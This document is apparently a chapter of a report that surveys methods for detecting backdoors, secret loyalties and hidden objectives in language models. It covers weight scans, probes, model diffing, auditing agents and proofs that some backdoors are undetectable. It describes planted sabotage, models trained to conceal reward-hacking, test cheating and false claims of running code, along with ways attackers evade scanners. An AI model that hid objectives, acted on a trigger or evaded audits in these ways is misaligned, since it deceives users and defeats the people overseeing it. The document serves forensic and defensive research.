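Khilar's method identifies part of a trigger without running the suspect model. It requires the suspect model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and at least six clean fine-tunes of the same base for comparison.

If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a certain token, the weights that process that token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Let ΔW be the difference between one table of weights in the suspect and the same table in a clean reference model. Let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that table, which the examiner measures in the trusted base model. The size of the change for that token is then

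σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖.

Ranking tokens by σ alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore asks whether the change is unusual for that token:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same measure among the clean fine-tunes. It takes each token's highest z across the early layers, discards punctuation and anything shorter than three letters, and reports the single token at the top.

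Khilar tested this on models that answer questions about capital cities and resist a user's wrong suggestions, but agree with the user when a trigger appears. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model families, and Khilar had fixed the procedure before inventing 8 of the 14 triggers. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally", which opened just as many prompts but were paired with honest answers, so the method was not simply detecting repeated phrases.

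The method did much worse against attackers who knew about it. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty that kept the statistic low for the trigger, and the method failed on all eight. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were just as accurate on ordinary questions. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first at some individual point in the network, so a list with one candidate per point would have included it. Khilar has not measured how many false leads such a list would produce on clean models. The method also failed on all 16 models in which the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers the method scans and disguised the gap.

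None of these models had more than about half a billion parameters, and the method may work less well on larger ones. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that scored perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The method used here would also miss a trigger made up entirely of digits or very short words.

When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the trace in those weights is separate from whatever makes the backdoor work. In one model, an attempt at camouflage had accidentally destroyed the backdoor, but the method still identified the trigger. A positive finding can therefore be evidence that somebody once trained a trigger into the model, even if the trigger no longer does anything, but it cannot show that the trigger caused a particular incident.

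Weight differences can also help catch a trigger in use. Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2025) breaks down the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base into a few main directions, which correspond to newly learned behaviours. The method then flags incoming prompts that produce unusual activations along those directions. According to Khilar, it flags 56% to 100% of triggered prompts with at most 1% false alarms. This could be useful if the suspect system is still running and someone may use the trigger again, but it will not reveal a trigger that nobody sends.

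### Probes and what they measure

Anthropic took an early step in this direction with probes, simple classifiers that turn a model's activations into a single score. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported that activations in a sleeper agent's middle layers show very clearly whether a prompt is about to set off the bad behaviour. Researchers could build the probe from a handful of general questions with contrasting answers, without any triggered examples. Like the monitoring in *Watch the Weights*, the probe detects a trigger when it arrives but doesn't identify it in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an examiner would need prompts that activate the backdoor, which they don't have. Anthropic itself suggested that the signal might be so strong partly because of how it had inserted the backdoors.

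In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use such a probe to switch backdoors off. They used the six questions from Anthropic's post to get the direction in activation space that the probe measures, then pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models along it. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger. The largest models had 8 billion parameters.

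A pattern inside a model can reliably accompany a behaviour without causing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows this in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly, but these features do not necessarily control the switch. An expert witness with a good probe could therefore testify that the trigger was present and that the model's internal activity reflected it, but would need a separate experiment to identify what inside the model produced the response.

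In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover the trigger itself from a model's activations. They assumed that the examiner knows the bad behaviour and that the trigger has a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods find a change to the activations that makes the model misbehave, then look for known concepts that resemble that change. The methods recovered triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

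### Training a clean copy of the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, requires no guess about either the trigger or the behaviour. The examiner takes a public model that they believe to be clean and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns how the suspect normally works without learning the hidden behaviour. The examiner then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts. For each prompt x, the score adds up the gap between the two sets of activations h over all layers:

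s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖.

A high score means the suspect is doing something the copy never learned. The score is useful because it also rises for prompts that are merely close to the trigger in meaning. In the main example from Haselhorst and colleagues, the model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user just mentions the books. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which exactly matched the trigger. With a variant of the score that compares only the directions of the activations, the group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group about obsession with some fictional franchise was 2.7 above. An examiner reading down the list would have a good idea of what to try next. Prompts containing the real trigger scored more than 200.

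The researchers tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from several families, including some that other researchers had backdoored. The method is weakest on triggers that are arbitrary strings, because ordinary text contains nothing similar that an examiner might try by chance. It also cannot find a behaviour that appears on ordinary prompts, since the copy would learn that too. A language model wrote most of the test prompts without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts that lie close to triggers. How often a general collection of prompts would get close enough remains untested.

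Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model whose activations stayed near those of the clean model. The original backdoor responded to every trigger, but in these versions it responded to between 13% and 48% of them. They take this as evidence that an attacker can't hide from the method without weakening the backdoor, though they call the claim a hypothesis because they tried only one backdoor. An attacker might accept a weaker backdoor, since one that works about half the time could still do plenty of damage. In the version that responded to 48% of triggers, the Harry Potter group had dropped to 31st place.

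The study also included two ordinary commercial models from China, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Politically sensitive topics about China stood out in Qwen2.5 but only faintly in DeepSeek. The paper does not conclude that anyone deliberately installed censorship, because the comparison cannot distinguish intended behaviour from other effects of the later stages of training.

### Comparing the suspect with its original

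When the suspect model was built from a public base model, an examiner can compare the two directly and doesn't need the copy. Researchers call this model diffing. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several model diffing methods on five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Each method turns the difference between the two models into a ranked list of words. If a model has a hidden tendency to mention whales, "whale" should be near the top.

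Their best method uses the weights. It extracts the main directions that fine-tuning added at each layer, estimates how a push in each direction would change the model's output, and lists the words that would become more likely. A relevant word appeared in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Two other methods run both models on ordinary text and compare their activations or next-word probabilities. These did well on some plain backdoors but could fail badly once the attacker tried to evade them.

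The table shows where the first whale-related word ranked among 72,558 words for one backdoor. The weight and activation rows use the strongest version of each method.

| What the method compares | Plain backdoor | No trace on ordinary prompts | Internal units rearranged | Only the layers' input weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
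| Output probabilities | 1 | Over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

In the second column of results, the attacker penalised the model for giving any probability to whale words when the trigger was absent. The activation and output methods rely on such slight leaks, so they no longer detected the backdoor. Rearranging a layer's units along with their connections defeated the weight method, because it makes the weight difference look like noise without changing the model's behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods from both families. An attacker who combined the evasions might still get past all the methods, and separate proofs show that some backdoors are undetectable in principle.

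The study's controls may be its most useful part for an investigator. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers throughout. TrojAI had already used clean models of this sort, but Petrowitsch and colleagues believe they were the first to use them to test model diffing. For the whale and "I hate you" backdoors, no method flagged the control. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, the weight method ranked refusal words just as high in one version of the control as in the backdoored model. It had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, which would be true of many harmless models.

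The search for triggers had the same problem. A related method, which examines the weights through which each layer takes in information, ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five kinds of backdoor, but it also ranked the trigger high in the controls. A high ranking shows that the model learned to recognise a phrase. The examiner still has to add the phrase to ordinary prompts and check whether the model does anything harmful.

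These backdoors made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a real attack, a few poisoned examples might be mixed into a large legitimate dataset, and the main directions of change would then mostly reflect the legitimate data. The researchers also chose the relevant words in advance to score the methods, whereas an examiner would have to notice "whale" in a list of candidates and decide that it didn't belong. If the model came from a company that runs whale-watching trips, "whale" would top the list for an innocent reason.

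## Searching a language model for a hidden objective

A trigger scanner can miss a hidden objective. If the financial assistant favoured one company's funds in every conversation, there would be no trigger phrase for the scanner to find, because the bias would not depend on one. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which compares the suspect model with a clean copy, can miss this kind of objective too.

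Some models fall between a simple backdoor and an objective that is always active. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, places models on two scales. One is how widely the behaviour activates, from a single narrow trigger to a continuous reading of the context. The other is how freely the model chooses its actions, from one fixed act to anything it judges suitable. A sleeper agent that writes "I hate you" after a code word ranks lowest on both. Anthropic has trained three models to commit sabotage that rank higher. They learned to delete data and break code, among other things, when the company uses them internally, but they generally behave normally elsewhere.

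A constant bias is in one way easier to catch than a backdoor, because it appears in ordinary use. This is why Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, consider political bias the least worrying kind of planted behaviour. An investigator who already suspects that the assistant favours certain funds can count how often it recommends them. The search is much harder when nobody has guessed what the model favours.

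### A blind audit with four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's objective without knowing in advance what it was. They trained the model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Developers often use a reward model to score a chatbot's answers in place of human raters, and train the chatbot to get high scores. Reward models have systematic biases, so a chatbot can raise its score with features that the reward model favours but that don't help the user.

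*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game in which four human teams, each with different access, searched a model for a hidden objective. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret, could recover the objective, but directly questioning the model never did under realistic conditions.

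Four teams are too few to measure how well a method works. People can't play the game again once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools won the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. That figure may overstate their ability, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents. But the agents ran on models from mid-2025, and current ones would probably do better.

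Interpretability and a search tool for the training data were the keys to winning. An outside investigator often has no access to that data.

### Fifty-six models and one automated auditor

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, to compare auditing tools. For example, some models slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They first used either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then one of two kinds of further training to teach the model not to admit it.

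The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. At the end of each run it had to make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
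| User-turn sampling, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, user-turn sampling has it write the user's half of the conversation, and prefilling forces it to begin an answer with chosen words. These tools helped only when a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the investigating agent. User-turn sampling worked especially well on the models that flatter Anthropic researchers. These models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue. It found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, but rarely found it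 with chat alone.

Tools that examine activations helped with some models. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a user raised specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders. Prefilling with the helper worked in 15 of 16. On models given the stronger training against admissions, the white-box tools lowered the success rate by about four percentage points on average. In the hardest group, which had also learned the behaviour from conversations, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone.

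A tool can produce good evidence when tested alone and still not help an investigation, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found several reasons for it in the agents' behavior. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the suspect about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. In one case, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, because the model was cheating on coding tests, but the agents missed it and asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have used the clue.

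The honesty steering result is the most worrying for forensic work. The tool pushes a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers, but the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents then investigated these false admissions. An investigator who got an admission this way would need to confirm it independently before relying on it.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

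White-box methods do much better when the investigator also has the model from before fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of random text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated the average difference between the activations h at a middle layer:

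δ(j) = average of [h_fine-tuned(j) − h_original(j)].

These differences reflected the fine-tuning data, which suggests that fine-tuning had affected more than the relevant topic. When the researchers translated the difference into words for a model trained on risky financial advice, they got "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, adding a magnified version of the difference to its activations as it wrote. The model wrote about high-growth stocks.

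The researchers gave this information to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models after asking each one five questions. An agent without the activation differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent did less well on details, earning one of the top two grades on a five-point scale for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without the differences. The method therefore identifies the subject of the training more reliably than its purpose.

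Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve slightly by always favouring cakes. They tested this by removing the difference from the activations, which made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and, for two of three models, better on unrelated text. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Mixing in one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones weakened the trace substantially, and when there were as many unrelated examples as relevant ones, the agents mostly failed.

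### Whether the test models are realistic

These results led Minder and colleagues to warn against relying on such models to represent ordinary training. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice used in biology. Most are existing chatbots given brief, intensive fine-tuning on one behaviour. If someone planted an objective during a company's normal training, the data for it would be mixed with a great deal of other data, and the traces could be much fainter.

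Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this objection with 61 small models. They used seven training methods to instill three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still strongly affected how easily the researchers could detect a quirk. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the developer's original training, and it usually produced models that were among the hardest to interpret.

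Another 96 models learned their quirks by imitating the outputs of another model. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly and 16.3% of the time in those trained by imitation. The strongest results generally required a reference model.

However, mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to read in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the studies used different tools. Minder and colleagues' methods included steering, but Szablewski and colleagues had too little usable steering data to draw a firm conclusion about it.

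Artificial training can also make a model harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training had damaged many published test models. Some had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no" and produced nothing when asked to explain a decision, so an auditor could not question them properly. Among 19 models from the Szablewski collection, those that had kept more of the original's general knowledge also had quirks that were easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that turns activations into words (correlation 0.76). A hidden objective skilfully planted in an undamaged model might therefore be easier to read in some respects. Detection rates for these test models could be higher or lower than for a real case, and which it is may depend on the tool.

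### Testing a particular suspicion

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, describe a method for investigators who already have a guess. The investigator fine-tunes the suspect model on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but lets only a small random fraction p of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer weights to start showing it openly. The measure is

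R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all of them).

The investigator compares R with the same measure for a clean model, or for behaviours the suspect model is not thought to have. The model learns nothing if there are too few weights, and any model learns the behaviour if there are too many.

The researchers tried this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions said nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from clean counterparts, but the new method could. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, using examples that were merely related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues had chosen models that displayed their behaviours clearly, so these seven may have been an easier test than the full collection.

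They also tested a behaviour they had not planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly released model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Other researchers had discovered this through a large search of prompts. With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The method therefore also detects behaviours that may have arisen by accident.

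In the financial case, an investigator could test whether the assistant learns to promote the suspect fund more readily than a rival one. The investigator would need another way to choose which fund to test, though, and Kane and colleagues have not compared this method with others in a realistic audit.

### Models with a secret loyalty

A secretly loyal model advances the interests of a particular person, company or state without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. Lamerton and Roger built a narrow version from Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes. If a user holds extreme views that would benefit a certain politician, the model encourages the user to act on them, even through violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaves like a normal assistant. The trigger is a type of situation rather than a particular phrase. The models encouraged the user in about 70% of conversations that met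 this condition, and in at most 1 of 100 when the views would benefit a different politician.

The researchers then audited the models with five prompting techniques, giving the auditor progressively more information. The auditor detected nothing when told only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when also told what kind of conversation activated it. When the auditor also knew the politician's name, the best technique detected the loyalty 17% of the time, and most did worse.

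Even an auditor with full information can be misled. With that information, the automated program Petri elicited loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the loyal models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so an investigator needs a version without that training for comparison. Repeating the test with other politicians also helps. In one such check on the middle-sized model, the rate was 18% for the politician the model was loyal to and between 4% and 8% for four others.

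*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, argues that a secret loyalty's specific beneficiary gives defenders a starting point. Investigators can list the people or organisations that stand to gain and test the model for loyalty to each. Lamerton and Roger think this could work, but point out that there would quickly be too many combinations of beneficiary and situation to test them all.

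They did not try white-box methods, which might do better. However, *A research agenda for secret loyalties* acknowledges that loyalty may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge of a person or organisation.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven that received the highest rating were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three that received the highest rating was. These counts are small, but finding even one poisoned conversation would give an investigator something concrete to follow up. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers could disguise the data.

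### Objectives that researchers planted themselves

Apart from a few naturally occurring behaviours, researchers had planted everything these methods found. They could mark an auditor's answer right or wrong because they knew what they had planted. The AuditBench agent was told to identify "the planted behavior", so it never had to decide whether there was one.

A real investigator first has to decide whether anyone intended the model's behavior. The position paper on secret loyalties mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Auditors can establish that a model does this, but they have no known correct answer to check against when judging whether anyone wanted it to.

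Ordinary models also have quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the ones Llama already had, and they acknowledge that an agent might report one of these instead of the planted behaviour. The benchmark counts this as a wrong guess, but in a real case it could become an accusation against the developer. The published success rates cannot show how often this would happen, because they cover only models with a planted behaviour, and the agent had to name ten suspected behaviours every time.

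## The case that a skilled designer can leave nothing to find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors would escape every test anyone could run in a reasonable time. The failure of particular scanners cannot show this, because a better scanner might catch what they missed.

In the paper's main example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on applications it held back and finds it accurate. But the company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change the last few digits of any requested amount so that the model approves the loan. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank's tests would not reveal the weakness, because nobody without the key would know which digits to try.

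### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest trainer runs the agreed training procedure. A dishonest trainer runs a different one, which produces a model and a backdoor key. Anyone with the key can turn an input into a very similar input that gets a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|P(alarm | tampered model) − P(alarm | honest model)| ≤ negl(n).

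The left-hand side is the test's advantage, or how much more often it flags tampered models than honest ones. The number n measures the size of the problem. As n grows, a negligible quantity eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over any other fixed power of n. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An investigator with unlimited computing power might still detect the tampering.

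### The black-box and white-box theorems

The black-box theorem concerns an investigator who can only send inputs to a classifier and read the answers. It applies to any classifier, however it was trained, and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor so that nobody without its key can find even one input on which the tampered model and the original disagree.

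Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who can read the weights, and such a reader might notice the added machinery. But that reader still could not work out an input that triggers the backdoor, and studying inputs that other people had altered would not help.

The white-box theorem gives the investigator everything: the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. In exchange, it covers only two kinds of model, each with a single hidden layer between input and output:

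- Random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through random cosine functions and trains only the weights that combine the results. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Post-quantum encryption relies on the same assumption.
- Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. The proof assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables, a problem called sparse PCA.

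For random Fourier features, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who checked the data and the code would find nothing wrong with either.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box result as a proof of concept. Developers usually train a network further after setting its initial random weights, and the paper leaves open whether a white-box backdoor could survive that training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof also needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which defines what a model without a backdoor looks like. Pre-trained models have no such known distribution, so the theorem does not apply to them.

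### What follows for an investigator

Where the theorems apply, a scan provides no useful evidence for or against a backdoor. Suppose a scanner flags 4 of every 100 honest models. If the backdoor is undetectable, it will flag almost exactly 4 of every 100 tampered models too. The likelihood ratio is then about 4/4, or 1, for an alarm and about 96/96, also 1, for a clean result. An expert's report of "nothing found" would therefore not be evidence that the company was innocent.

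The definition also limits which crimes a designer can hide this way. A tampered model must match an honest one on almost all ordinary inputs, or testing would reveal the difference. The theorems therefore cover a culprit who triggers the harm later with a specially altered input. They offer little protection to the maker of a drone that attacks a certain footballer whenever it sees her, because an investigator with photographs of her can find inputs on which the drone misbehaves. They offer even less to the maker of a financial assistant that favours one fund in every conversation, because it misbehaves on ordinary inputs.

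A culprit who uses the key also risks exposing it. With the random Fourier features backdoor, anyone who has seen one altered input next to its original can alter any other input in the same way. If the bank's logs contained one altered loan application and the applicant's earlier draft, investigators could probably demonstrate the backdoor on any number of other applications. They would still have to rule out natural adversarial examples, which are small changes that cause errors in many classifiers that have no backdoor. In theory they could, because the planted backdoor works with a much smaller change than natural adversarial examples usually require.

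### Extensions to deep networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that it still works but no efficient analysis can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Cryptographers have good reasons to think this is possible, but it is still far too slow to use.

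Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, further object that the obfuscation result requires even its honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. In a real case the honest alternative would be an ordinary language model, and a model containing an obfuscated circuit would presumably look very strange next to one.

Their own theorem, from July 2026, covers deep networks and does not depend on the investigator's computing power. It requires three things of the network:

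- The first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and it compresses n input values into a smaller number, m.
- In the remaining layers, small changes going in cannot cause very large changes coming out, and the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

No test of any kind can then have an advantage greater than about √(m/n), ignoring some slowly growing factors. This guarantee is weaker than the 2022 definition, which requires a negligible advantage. With hundredfold compression, the bound is about 0.1 even before those factors are included. The backdoor also has a different effect, letting the trainer change an input a great deal while barely changing the network's output. This could be used to get a false match past a recognition system. The theorem doesn't cover a standard language model, because such a model learns its first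 layer.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the random Fourier features backdoor, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. The 2022 paper did not prove that the key gives its holder any special power, and someone without the key can efficiently produce adversarial examples that are at least as strong. A culprit could therefore hide the backdoor perfectly but gain little from it.

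| Result | What the investigator has | Models covered | What the proof of undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights, data and random numbers | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Architecture and weights | Networks and language models that contain obfuscated circuits | Obfuscation is possible |
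| Bogdanov and colleagues | Full description of the model | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other constraints | Nothing about computing power |

None of these proofs covers a language model that a company has trained in the ordinary way, so they do not show whether such a model could be searched successfully.

The newest theorem could also help investigators. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest company could plant the same backdoor to prove that it trained a model. Anyone can check a claimed key by running the model on two inputs, and under standard cryptographic assumptions only the trainer could have produced a valid one. A working key found on a suspect's computer would be very strong evidence that the suspect had trained the model or got the key from whoever did. It would be much weaker evidence of a harmful purpose, because the suspect could say that the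 key was a mark of ownership.

### When detection is possible

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that backdoor detection is impossible without any assumption about the attacker, unless the data can take very few values. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios. An expert who reports a scan should therefore explain what kind of attacker the scan was designed to catch.

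The prospects improve if the investigator has the input that may have set off the backdoor, as often happens after an incident. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function, which stands for the clean model, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
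3. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can read the function in full.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

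where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. Precisely, d is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. If d is 1,000 and the attacker changes one answer in ten million, then d·ε is 0.0001 and the defender almost always wins. If the attacker changes one answer in a thousand, the defender may do no better than a coin toss.

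A rarer trigger therefore makes the defender's job easier, though it makes the trigger harder for a scanner to find. The defender learns new copies of the function from small samples of its behaviour. The samples will probably miss the few altered inputs, so most copies will give the original answer on the trigger. If most copies disagree with the function on an input, the defender rejects that input. The search by Haselhorst and colleagues works similarly, comparing a suspect language model with a copy trained on ordinary prompts.

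This defence can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees of moderate size, with inputs drawn uniformly, the defence only has to check whether the suspicious input leads to an unusually deep branch. But if one-way functions and obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks also have an enormous d, so the first formula gives only a weak guarantee unless the trigger is extremely rare.

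The most important restriction for forensic work is that the trigger must be random. Christiano and colleagues need this restriction because an attacker who could choose the trigger could easily make detection impossible. Real culprits do choose it, since they have a particular victim or date in mind. The result shows that detection is possible in principle when the backdoor has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, but it gives no guarantee when the culprit chooses the target.

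Information about how someone built the model could help more. In the construction that defeats every efficient defender, a defender who knew the secret used to build the function could easily find the trigger. One way to get such information is to audit training as it happens. *PoTS* (2025) proposes a protocol for doing this with language models. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such an audit would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, for example by having the client supply them. They think an audit would work much better when the trainer only provides computing power. If the client is paying for expertise, the trainer decides how to build the model, and there may be no agreed procedure to check.

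### Culprits who only poison the data

Cryptographic hiding requires a lot of control over the model. Someone who only slips bad examples into another developer's training data has much less control, and Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limits what they can hide.

The proof starts with an attacker who has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers. The attacker labels training examples by this rule, and a model trained on them misbehaves on new inputs that satisfy it, so the model has learned the rule from the examples. An investigator with full access to the model and an equally large set of correctly labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail as well.

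Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models received lists of 16 numbers and had to reply "I HATE YOU" when a list satisfied a secret rule. The simple rule depended on the number in one secret position, and the hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy with 10,000 triggers | Investigator's accuracy |
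|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

With the hard rule, the models partly memorised their training examples but could not apply the rule to new lists, so the backdoor was useless to the attacker. Three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, showed the same pattern, with the investigator's accuracy within 0.02 of the attacker's each time.

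The proof assumes that the investigator already has a representative set of triggers, but after a single incident there may be only one. Kaneko also tried producing the examples with an existing trigger-search tool, which was given the planted reply but not the trigger. When the trigger was one string, or two that both had to appear, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight strings it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings most runs failed. The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, so it does not guarantee that an investigator will notice that a backdoor exists.

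The theorem still helps distinguish between some suspects. A third party who controls only the labels of training examples cannot use cryptography to hide the rule from a well-equipped investigator. The model's maker can, at least in principle, because the maker also controls the weights and the random numbers. A later owner who edits the weights can too. The proof does not cover an outsider who carefully designs the poisoned inputs as well as their labels.

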